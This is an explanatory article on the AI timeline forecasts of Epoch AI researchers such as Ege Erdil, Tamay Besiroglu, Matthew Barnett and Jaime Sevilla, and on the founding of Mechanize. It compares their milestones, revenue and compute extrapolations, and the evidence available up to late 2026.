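# AI timelines of Epoch AI's researchers and the founding of Mechanize

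## Epoch AI and the dates its researchers have given

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that measures progress in artificial intelligence and tries to forecast it. It is best known for its data on how much computing power goes into training AI models, how fast that amount is growing, and how well new models do on difficult tests. Its researchers draw very different conclusions from these data about how soon AI will be able to do most human work.

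An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone. It is usually given as a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. In March 2025, two Epoch researchers gave medians for the same economic milestone that were at least twenty years apart. The next month, one of the two announced that he was starting Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, with a colleague who shared most of his views. The researcher who had given the other median joined them.

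### Origins, work and funding

Epoch grew out of a spare-time project. Henshall (2024), in *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, traces it to Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish mathematician and computer scientist who began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and found that nobody was systematically tracking trends in the field. Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos went through hundreds of papers and recorded how much computing power and data each important model had used. Volunteers joined them, and in early 2022 the group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covered more than a hundred models. The paper's success persuaded Sevilla to look for philanthropic money. At a retreat that April, the group decided to become an organisation and chose its name using a Twitter poll.

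Epoch AI's launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, named seven founders: Sevilla, Villalobos, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Their main aim from the start was to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. By the end of the first year, Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time posts, according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2022*.

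The work has since broadened. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes databases of models, chips and data centres, independent tests of new models, and economic modelling of what AI might do. Epoch also builds benchmarks, standard sets of problems for measuring AI. The best known is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions that OpenAI commissioned. Policymakers have found the data useful because both the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI applied stricter rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Heim told Henshall that no other database was as exhaustive or rigorous, but Heim was part of the founding group and so is not a neutral judge.

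Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records the first grant, $1.96 million in June 2022, made under the foundation's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from the foundation totalling about $47.8 million by October 2026, nearly half of it granted that month. The next largest stated sums are $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Epoch also does paid work for government bodies and for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that the staff were split on whether faster AI progress is good and that the organisation was "decidedly neutral".

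Four people matter most for the timelines. Sevilla was Epoch's first director and is now its chief executive. Besiroglu, the associate director until 2025, worked on the economics of computing and had earlier led strategy at the forecasting website Metaculus. An early copy of *Announcing Epoch* lists Ege Erdil as a technical adviser while he was still an undergraduate at Middle East Technical University in Turkey. He became a researcher at Epoch and the staff member most closely associated with long timelines. Matthew Barnett, a computer science graduate of the University of California, Berkeley, argued for much shorter ones. All four are credited on GATE, a model of how AI automation might spread through the economy, which Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page dates to 21 March 2025. One week later Epoch released the debate in which Erdil and Barnett set out how much they disagreed.

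### Why the milestone matters

Two timelines disagree only if they are about the same event. In *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023), a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Erdil gave dates for two different events, as did Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI. Erdil's median for when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely was 40 years away, or about 2063. His median for when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023 was 2177. Either date could be quoted as "Erdil's AI timeline", though they are more than a century apart.

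Most of the forecasts from Epoch's staff concern one of three milestones.

Erdil's usual milestone is the full automation of remote work, meaning AI that can do everything people now do in jobs that need only a computer. The milestone concerns what AI can do, and employers might take years to use that ability, or laws might stop them. In the comments under *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo made the same distinction and expected AI to replace workers later than it became able to. The milestone also leaves out much of the economy. In a podcast that Epoch AI published in September 2025, Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, the organisation's head of data and trends, discussed an estimate that only about 30% of US working time goes on tasks that could be done entirely remotely.

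Growth above 5% a year is a milestone that anyone can check against official statistics. US output has grown by around 2% a year for decades, which doubles it roughly every 35 years. At 5% it would double every 14 years. Erdil proposed the threshold in the March 2025 debate and asked for it to hold "for a couple of years in a row", but did not specify whether he meant the US or the whole world. But growth depends on much besides AI's abilities. It could lag behind them if robots are scarce or firms are slow to change, or run ahead of them for a while because building data centres and chip factories counts towards output before anyone uses them.

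AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the loosest of the three. Roughly, it means AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, but each speaker defines it differently. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Sevilla for the podcast AXRP in October 2024, used the term for AI that could take over scientific and technological progress from humans. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything. A system could meet Filan's description and still fail at many ordinary jobs.

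Barnett's estimates in the debate differed by years depending on the milestone. His median for AI with the abilities needed for economic growth of 30% a year was 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less. His median for the growth itself was about 20 years or slightly longer, because he was only 70 to 80% sure that human-level AI would lead to growth that fast. If the abilities have an 80% chance of leading to the growth, the growth reaches a 50% chance only when the abilities are 63% likely to exist (0.5 divided by 0.8). If that chance is 70%, the abilities must be 71% likely to exist. Either point falls some years after the median for the abilities, even if the economy responds at once.

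### The forecasts up to the end of 2025

The table below lists the main forecasts in order of publication. Besides the 2023 dialogue, it draws on Filan's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Epoch AI's transcript of the March 2025 debate, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, Erdil's essay *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), and the September 2025 podcast. Cotra and Kokotajlo never worked at Epoch and are included for comparison. Where a forecaster gave a number of years, the table shows the equivalent calendar date.

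| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate as given | Calendar date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 4 years | 2027 | *AI Timelines* |
| Nov 2023 | Cotra | Same | 13 years | 2036 | *AI Timelines* |
| Nov 2023 | Erdil | Same | 40 years | 2063 | *AI Timelines* |
| Oct 2024 | Sevilla | AI can take over science and technology from humans | No median; a window of 2030 to 2050 | 2030–2050 | Filan |
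| 28 Mar 2025 | Erdil | Growth above 5% a year | About 35 years | About 2060 | Epoch AI |
| 28 Mar 2025 | Barnett | Same | 10 to 15 years | 2035–2040 | Epoch AI |
| 28 Mar 2025 | Erdil | AI can do any job that could be done remotely | About 30 years | About 2055 | Epoch AI |
| 17 Apr 2025 | Erdil | AI can do "literally everything" done remotely | Around 2045 | 2045 | Patel |
| 17 Apr 2025 | Besiroglu | Same | Five years or 20% sooner than Erdil | 2040–2041 | Patel |
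| 26 Apr 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years; 30% chance within 10 | About 2045 | Erdil |
| 4 Sept 2025 | Edelman | AI can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a human | 2035; 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050 | 2035 | Epoch AI |
| 4 Sept 2025 | Sevilla | Same | 2034, as the single likeliest year | 2034 | Epoch AI |

In 2024, Sevilla thought that the computing power needed to train AGI lay somewhere in a very wide range. His window of 2030 to 2050 was a rough guess at when the largest training runs might climb through much of that range, not an ordinary forecast of AGI. His 2034 is a mode, the year he considered most likely, and a mode can fall well before the median when a forecaster thinks long delays are possible. The two entries therefore do not show that his timeline shortened between 2024 and 2025. The transcript of the September podcast has no speaker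 labels, but the order of question and answer suggests that Edelman gave 2035 and Sevilla 2034. If that is the wrong way round, each date is off by only one year.

Erdil's median date for the automation of remote work moved from 2063 in November 2023 to 2045 in April 2025. The milestone had become slightly harder, from 99% of jobs to everything, so the real change is, if anything, larger. He told Barnett that he had cut his estimate from 40 years to 30 mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. He cut it again from 30 years to 20 within a month, for a milestone worded almost the same way, and did not mention the earlier figure in his April essay. Such a large unexplained revision suggests that the numbers are rough judgements, and that a five-year gap between two forecasters, such as the one between Erdil and Besiroglu, means very little.

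The forecasts also overlap more than their medians suggest. Erdil gave full automation of remote work a 30% chance by 2035, the year Edelman named for a similar milestone, and Edelman's 90% interval stretches to 2045 or beyond, which includes Erdil's median. The gap between Erdil and Barnett on growth is harder to explain away, because they were answering the same question in the same conversation. Erdil put that gap at about a factor of three, and Barnett said he was about as far from Amodei as Erdil was from him.

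### "AGI is still 30 years away"

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, released on 17 April 2025, Patel asked Erdil when he expected a "drop-in remote worker replacement", an AI that could take over a remote employee's job as it stands. Erdil said around 2045, 20 years away, and Besiroglu gave an earlier date. Many people know Erdil's view only through the episode's title, which does not match his answer. A moment later Patel asked why it would take "another 30" to automate remote work fully, and the episode's first chapter is headed "AGI will take another 3 decades".

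The 30 years in the title more likely comes from Erdil's estimate of 30 years for remote jobs, given on Epoch's own podcast three weeks earlier, or from rounding, than from a definition of AGI that could include physical jobs, since Patel attached the figure to remote work. In his written introduction, Patel more accurately attributes "2045+ timelines" to the two guests. The essay is the better guide to Erdil's position in April 2025, because he chose its wording himself and attached a probability to an earlier date.

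### Personal views and Epoch's models

These dates are the researchers' own, not Epoch's. In June 2024 Sevilla told Henshall that his colleagues' personal predictions for AI on the scale of the industrial revolution ranged from a decade to a century away. The article first gave the near end as one year and was corrected the next day. At the time, one of Epoch's published models gave a median date of 2033 for such AI, which was about the earliest date its staff predicted. The researchers evidently did not treat the output of even their own models as their forecast.

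Erdil and Barnett were not chosen to represent equally large camps at Epoch. In their debate, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, Barnett said his forecasts were usually at or near the fast end when Epoch's staff compared theirs internally. He thought Villalobos and Ho had similar or at most slightly shorter timelines, and he described Erdil as the most conservative person there. Erdil wrote in his April essay that many others at Epoch expected full automation of remote work far sooner than he did.

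## Erdil and Besiroglu's case for long timelines

Erdil and Besiroglu worked from much the same data as people who expected AGI by 2030, but disagreed with them about how many abilities AI still lacked and whether it could rapidly speed up its own development. They set out their reasons in April 2025, in Patel's interview with both of them and in Erdil's essay nine days later. Patel disclosed in his introduction to the episode that he had invested in Mechanize, but he spent much of the conversation making the case for shorter timelines. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the interview almost point by point in *You Better Mechanize* (2025).

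### Counting the missing abilities

Besiroglu began by telling Patel that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, or one billion to ten billion times, over the previous ten years. In that time AI had gained roughly three broad abilities, about one for every three orders of magnitude: playing complex games, using language, and the abstract reasoning needed for mathematics and coding. To do all remote work, AI might still need to stay coherent over long projects, act on its own, and understand images and sound as fully as people do. But Besiroglu thought computing power could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power supply and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the past rate, that growth would add about one more ability.

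Erdil had estimated when this limit would arrive a few weeks earlier, on *How Close Are We to AGI?* (2025), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He expected the rapid growth in computing power to end by about 2030, and AI progress to slow with it.

Patel objected that the latest abilities had taken little extra computing power. Turning a language model into a chatbot had taken about 1% more, and training models to reason had also taken only a small fraction of the total. He argued that using a computer independently might be just as easy to add. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy to add only in hindsight, because a developer in 2015 would have lacked the chips, data and efficient models it depended on. Mowshowitz thought this reply helped Patel's case, because it showed that problems which look insurmountable become easy once the tools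 improve. He added that better algorithms were making each unit of computing power go further. Easy final steps can follow years of difficult preparation, but AI companies might already have finished much of it by 2025.

Erdil also thought that most people underestimate how much a job involves. He told Patel that AI systems could not yet book a flight properly. He expected them to manage it by the end of 2025, but thought it would have little effect on the economy, because even travel agents spend only a small part of their time on bookings. Patel answered that other computer work consists of similar steps. Erdil replied that everything people do likewise consists of moving parts of the body, and that the hard part is combining the movements.

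Mowshowitz had o3, an OpenAI model, break a travel agent's work into six parts, and he estimated that AI could already do most of them or soon would. He pointed out that if AI did 90% of the work of ten employees, one of them could do the rest and the employer could dismiss the other nine. This is a good objection to Erdil's claim that partial automation would have little effect, but it matters less for the date he forecasts, because his milestone requires AI to do the last 10% as well.

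The two sides also disagreed about which tests to trust. Patel cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, AI would be able to complete tasks of a month or a year by 2030. Erdil replied that METR's tasks had to be compact and easy to score, whereas real assignments come with vague instructions and a large body of existing code. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish a newly released video game without having seen any guides to it. Anthropic's Claude had recently spent 48 hours stuck in one cave in an old Pokémon game, although Erdil noted that it could probably have given a human player decent advice on getting out.

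### From Nvidia's revenue to a date

Erdil could not get a date from a count of abilities, and he knew of no benchmark that measured how much remote work AI could do, so he used revenue instead. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most other countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

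He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that sum. He chose Nvidia because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to the whole industry. If its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 growth had been closer to linear, with annualised revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic. Under linear growth, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. Erdil instead assumed that it falls by about 30% with each doubling.

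A simple example, using numbers that are not Erdil's, shows how much this matters. Revenue that starts at $156 billion a year reaches $20 trillion after seven doublings. If the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, the second takes 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 years. The later ones take 2.0, 2.9, 4.2, 5.9 and 8.5 years, for a total of 26 years. If the first doubling takes nine months instead, the total is between 19 and 20 years, close to Erdil's median. The table shows the totals for gentler slowdowns.

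| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years for seven doublings, if the first takes one year |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |

Erdil wrote that the figure of 30% affected the date but that any slowdown would still lead to a multi-decade timeline. The illustration does not support this, since a 10% fall adds only three years. His conclusion depends on a fairly sharp slowdown, and his main precedent for one was the dotcom boom. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After inflation, it has doubled at most twice since. That shows such growth can stop suddenly, but it is a single case.

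Revenue is also an uncertain guide to how close AI is to automating work. AI could do $20 trillion worth of work without customers paying Nvidia $20 trillion for chips. If chip sales came to a tenth of the value of the work, the target would be $2 trillion, which revenue in the illustration would reach in six to seven years even with the 30% slowdown. Revenue could also overstate how close automation is, because companies buy chips in the hope of future business, before AI has replaced any workers.

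In the interview, Erdil and Besiroglu treated revenue as weak evidence. Patel asked whether OpenAI earning $100 billion a year would convince them that AI was close to transforming the economy. Besiroglu put the chance of that revenue at about 40% and said it would not change his mind much, though $500 billion would. Erdil remarked that people pay trillions of dollars for oil. By the same reasoning, AI could earn trillions without being able to do every remote job. Unlike a test score, revenue does show that customers find AI worth paying for. Erdil's calculation is more useful for showing how much the industry would have to grow than for choosing between 2035 and 2045.

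### Moravec's paradox and the supply of computing power

Erdil also compared his 20-year timeline with how much computing power the world could afford. He assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of today's remote workers. He put one brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip at the time. At that rate, all human brains together perform about 10²⁵ operations per second.

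If the price of computing kept falling at the usual rate, in 20 years a dollar would buy 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ per second, ten times the figure for all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform only 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, equivalent to four million brains.

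Erdil used Moravec's paradox to explain why AI might need as much computing power as a brain even though a pocket calculator beats anyone at arithmetic. The paradox is that skills people find effortless are often the hardest for machines. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) gave an evolutionary explanation. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement, which survival depends on, so the brain does them very efficiently. Mathematics is too recent for evolution to have improved it in the same way, so machines can easily overtake people at it. He suggested that skills at which the best people far outperform the average are likely to be automated early. He expected software engineering and the abstract reasoning in scientific research to be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

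In his April essay, Erdil used the same idea to predict costs. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at writing the kind of research report OpenAI's Deep Research agent produces. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on tasks at which people are more efficient.

This calculation matches the milestone less closely than it appears to. Erdil started from the brains of remote workers but compared the supply of computing power with every brain in the world, including those of children, farmers and people asleep. If a billion people did remote work for a quarter of the week, the target would be 40 times lower. The figure for a single brain is also uncertain, and Erdil's earlier essay gave a range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. The method can also produce much earlier dates. Epoch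 AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recounts that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ in 1999 and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Kurzweil's date was for the first human-level systems, whereas Erdil wanted enough computing power to match everyone.

Moravec's paradox was originally about perception and movement, which matter little in most remote jobs. To apply it to office work, Erdil had to argue that planning and acting independently are evolutionarily old skills too. Patel objected that long-term planning is what separates people from other animals, so it must be recent and AI should learn it quickly. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead because language and culture let them learn from one another. He said an AI that combined the abilities of animals with what models could already do might be AGI. Mowshowitz called the comparison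 absurd, and said that if animals can pursue long-term goals, so can language models.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he argues that nobody has tested it and that it reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the tasks that remain are those that fit the paradox. He also points out that computer vision was a standard example of a skill machines could not master until deep learning improved it dramatically around 2012. This example suggests that AI can master an evolutionarily old skill quite suddenly. Narayanan does not share the short-timelines view, however, since he also doubts that AI will soon be superhuman at open-ended reasoning.

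### Why Erdil doubted a software-only singularity

If AI could take over AI research, none of these trends would be a reliable guide. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more and smarter AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Patel added that experiments on more efficient models would need less compute, so the same chips could run more of them. Besiroglu accepted the logic but doubted the size of the effect.

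Erdil gave three reasons for doubt. First, research involves much more than writing code and reasoning about results, so he expected it to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. He also thought the abstract reasoning in research would be automated early, which is compatible with this only if the rest of the job is much harder to automate. Second, progress depends on experiments, which need computing power and data. Third, many improvements to algorithms work only in very large models, so researchers without more chips might not discover or benefit from them.

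Besiroglu offered Patel some indirect evidence that computing power matters. AI algorithms began to improve faster just as companies began to use far more chips, and most of the advances came from laboratories with many chips. Several of the best-known advances were ways to make better use of hardware, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Patel replied that correlation does not prove causation, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less computing power. Erdil answered that a company can also fail for lack of good researchers, so OpenAI's lead did not show that chips were unimportant.

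Patel also cited a survey by Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said they would still make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. Erdil thought such answers were weak evidence about the whole industry, because each researcher benefits from discoveries that others make with more chips. Besiroglu admitted that the available data were poor and wished AI companies would publish their own comparisons of well-equipped and poorly equipped teams.

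Later research has not settled the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. On its main assumptions they can do so easily, which would allow research to speed up without more chips, but they can hardly do so at all when the calculation accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. It is less favourable to Besiroglu on whether research gets harder too quickly for AI researchers to keep up, citing estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research. All of these estimates suggest that growth in research labour would outpace the increasing difficulty, though the data are limited.

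Erdil called his own arguments "not very strong" and gave a software-only singularity about a 10% chance within ten years. He defined it as algorithmic progress becoming ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months, while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled. If his arguments failed, he thought such a singularity was about as likely as not. Together, these estimates imply about a 20% chance that his arguments would fail, assuming the singularity could happen only if they did.

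His estimate also depends on when AGI arrives. Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI came in 2027, and Besiroglu said "quite high", because AGI that early would mean most of the progress had come from better algorithms. Mowshowitz concluded that the dispute about an intelligence explosion was mostly about how much of AI's progress requires more chips. That seems right, and it means Erdil's doubts about a software-only singularity are not independent support for his long timeline.

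### Explosive growth after broad automation

Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that they still expected AI to have large effects, with economic growth of about 30% a year instead of 3%, enough to double output in under three years. Besiroglu disliked the term "intelligence explosion", which he compared to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Steam power mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. He expected AI to transform the economy in the same broad way.

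Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the size of the human population holds back growth, because a company can reinvest its profits in machines but cannot manufacture workers. If AI could do people's jobs, companies could add workers by buying chips, and use the extra output to buy more. Besiroglu roughly calculated for Patel that an H100, which costs about $30,000, might earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year if it could run software as capable as a human brain. It would then pay for itself in well under a year, and he thought the economy might double in about a year. AI was far from this in 2025. Erdil estimated that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100, a figure that had not risen since the release of ChatGPT.

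Mowshowitz was puzzled that the guests spent so long on obstacles to progress but still predicted 30% growth. They answered that shortages matter most when only one input grows. AI researchers in a data centre cannot quickly supply themselves with more chips, whereas an economy full of AI workers can expand its factories, power supply, research and data together.

Patel raised the economists' objection that the slowest sectors would hold back the rest. Erdil replied that workers displaced by automation would move into those sectors, and that critics needed to say which tasks would stay slow and how much of the economy they made up. He considered regulation the strongest objection, and said it was not unreasonable to see a 10 to 20% chance that worldwide rules would prevent explosive growth.

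Erdil and Besiroglu were less convincing on the value of intelligence. Besiroglu said a lack of good reasoning was not holding back the world economy. Mowshowitz found this absurd, given how much people spend on education. When Patel asked whether a million people like the mathematician John von Neumann would raise growth more than a million ordinary people, Erdil agreed they would raise it much more. If so, very capable AI might speed up some industries well before it could do every remote job.

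Erdil did not expect economic growth to bring his date forward, because he thought growth would accelerate only after AI had automated much of the economy. But he had told the Future of Life Institute that partial automation could shorten timelines. In GATE, the economic model he had worked on at Epoch, automating half of all tasks might raise output enough to pay for many more chips and much more research. With GATE's standard settings, all human work, including physical work, was automated in 10 to 15 years. Erdil warned that the model was not meant as a forecast and doubted that recent progress in algorithms brought AGI closer as fast as GATE assumed. Even so, his estimate of 20 years to automate remote work alone holds only if partial automation adds fairly little to investment, and his April essay does not estimate how much it would add.

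## Shorter forecasts within Epoch, and the evidence since 2025

Barnett accepted most of Erdil's premises but still expected the economy to change two to three times sooner than Erdil did. In the debate Epoch AI published in March 2025, he agreed that AI models lacked agency, the ability to make a plan and adapt it as circumstances change. He also agreed that computing power could not keep growing at its current pace for more than about ten years. But he doubted that the remaining weaknesses would take decades to fix, because earlier ones had disappeared quickly.

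### Barnett's case for 10 to 15 years

Barnett started from much the same list of abilities that Besiroglu would use a few weeks later to argue for long timelines. He reasoned that AI had gained three of them in about ten years, so if only three or four remained, it might have them all in another 10 to 15. Erdil replied, as Besiroglu later did to Patel, that computing power could not grow by nearly as much again. Barnett conceded this but suggested that agency alone might be very valuable. Erdil expected one more advance on the scale of reasoning by 2030, but guessed that it would be something other than agency.

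Barnett was also more impressed by how quickly models came to do well on each new test. Within a year, they had gone from little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to outscoring the graduate students who provided the human baseline. Erdil thought that models were solving old puzzles but still failing new ones that were just as easy for a person. He described two that Colin Fraser, a critic of language models, had given them.

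In the first puzzle, one of a series of numbered files contains a password, and opening a file costs a dollar. The model is told that if a file is empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, because if that one were empty, they all would be. In the second puzzle, the password is worth $3 and could be in any of ten files. Finding it costs about $5 on average, so the best choice is not to look. Even reasoning models opened files at random in the first puzzle, and models usually lost money in the second. Barnett expected AI to solve problems of this kind within a few years, and Erdil thought it would take longer.

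Barnett believed that much of their disagreement was about transfer learning, or how far training on one kind of task helps with others. Before language models existed, he would not have expected them to converse fluently on subjects absent from their training data, and their success at this made him optimistic about the next obstacles. Erdil replied that training models to solve problems had not made them inventive. They could recall far more mathematics than any one person, yet he had never seen one produce an interesting new definition.

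Erdil and Barnett agreed more about how to teach models agency. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of data on models carrying out plans would be enough, but nobody had that data. Barnett suggested training models on recordings of people at work until they could complete some tasks, then using reinforcement learning so that they learned from their own successes. Erdil called this probably the most promising approach, and it resembles their founding plan for Mechanize.

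Some of the gap between Erdil and Barnett predates their close study of AI. Erdil would once have put growth of 30% a year about 200 years away, and Barnett's early guess was the late 21st century. Barnett asked why Erdil did not "update all the way" at once if new evidence kept shortening his timeline. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. Erdil said he had not changed his estimate often enough to reveal a bias.

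### Ordinary work and the "country of geniuses"

Neither man accepted the popular idea of a "country of geniuses in a data center", in which AI scientists transform the world mainly by reasoning. Barnett pointed out that biological researchers earn a tiny share of all wages. He expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work across the economy, such as manufacturing, maintenance and organising other workers.

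Erdil argued that extra geniuses would quickly become less useful. The Duke of Wellington supposedly said Napoleon's presence was worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons in one army would not be worth 400,000. Similarly, once researchers have deduced what they can from the available data, they need more experiments. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, which suggested to Erdil that the state of science and technology mattered more than either man's brilliance.

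Barnett himself raised the best reply, that if perhaps 0.01% of people are responsible for most discoveries, AI would have to copy only them. Erdil thought this underestimated what researchers do. He argued that they need agency and a memory for long projects, so an AI that could replace them would be close to being able to do all remote work.

On this view, success in mathematics is weak evidence about when AI will automate most jobs. Erdil admitted to Barnett that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics in 2023, when he thought AI would take perhaps twice as long to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He considered that error almost irrelevant to his timeline and was more worried that he had underestimated AI companies' revenue.

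### Sevilla and Edelman's extrapolation

Sevilla and Edelman reached dates close to Barnett's mainly by extending Epoch's trend lines. In their September 2025 podcast, they said that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Part of that growth came from making runs longer, which could not continue because companies want to release products quickly. Without that contribution, growth would be 2.5 to 3 times a year. They still expected a run of about 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade, a thousand times more than the largest in 2025.

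Edelman expected this to produce competent agents that could handle simple computer tasks cheaply and write all code. Sevilla agreed about the code but thought experienced engineers would still review it. Edelman replied that reviewers who rarely found a real mistake would soon stop looking. Both expected companies to adopt new abilities quickly, since OpenAI could add a feature to ChatGPT and reach its existing users at once.

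They also thought AI companies' revenue could double every year until 2030. An increase from $500 billion to $1 trillion in one year would equal about 1.7% of US output, so the claim that this could roughly double economic growth is plausible, although some of the revenue would come from abroad. They projected economic growth of 10% a year by 2035 and joked that economists would call this insanely high and AI researchers would call it insanely low. Erdil expected AI to raise output much more than many economists did. He told Barnett that AI might make output 5% higher by 2030 than it would otherwise be, while the economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated an increase of about 0.5% over ten years.

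Their boldest prediction about mathematics came true early. Sevilla thought that by the end of the decade AI would most likely have done the bulk of the work on one famous problem, after people had pointed it in the right direction. Edelman would not have been surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, within five years. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it 14 months later, in November 2026, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

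This supports Sevilla and Edelman's view that AI would do especially well in fields where answers can be checked, but it is much weaker support for the dates they forecast for AI doing all cognitive work. Patel (2026) writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the latest models can solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics but cannot do his video editor's job.

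### Nvidia's revenue since Erdil's essay

Erdil considered three paths for Nvidia's revenue to reach $20 trillion a year: linear growth, steady percentage growth and growth that slows by 30% with each doubling. In the last quarter it reported before his essay, Nvidia took in $39.3 billion, an annual rate of $157 billion. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, an annual rate of $463 billion. The table compares this later figure with where each path would be after seven quarters. For the slowing path, it uses first doublings of nine months to a year, as in the earlier illustration.

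| Path | Expected annualised revenue, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linear, rising by $20 billion each quarter | About $300 billion |
| Steady percentage growth, reaching $20 trillion in seven to eight years | $450–530 billion |
| Slowing by 30% with each doubling | $450–600 billion |
| Actual | $463 billion |

Revenue has clearly exceeded the linear path. The other two paths have barely begun to separate, so the total is not yet enough to distinguish them. But the slowdown has not appeared. Nvidia's revenue grew at an annual rate of about 64% over the first three of these quarters, and by 103% over the next four.

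Growing from $463 billion to $20 trillion takes about five and a half more doublings. At one doubling a year, the total would reach $20 trillion in 2032. If the next doubling takes a year and growth then slows as Erdil assumed, it would get there around the end of 2040. The date therefore still depends on the assumed slowdown, as it did in April 2025.

Erdil's 30% is a reasonable guess for a normal company. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investment firm ICONIQ showing that successful software companies' growth rates usually fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. OpenAI and Anthropic have not followed that pattern. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue grew by around 200 to 300%, and Anthropic's by around 800%. But the dotcom boom also looked unstoppable until it ended, so two more good years cannot rule out the kind of break Erdil had in mind.

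### Longer tasks

The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is stronger evidence against long timelines. In March 2025, AI could complete tasks that took a skilled person about an hour, succeeding half the time. At the pace Patel cited to Erdil, that length would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates that the best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours at the same success rate, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

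A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, had already found this rate, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power and could no longer grow so fast. The slowdown had not happened by November. If the current rate continues, AI could complete tasks that take a person a working month, about 170 hours, by autumn 2027.

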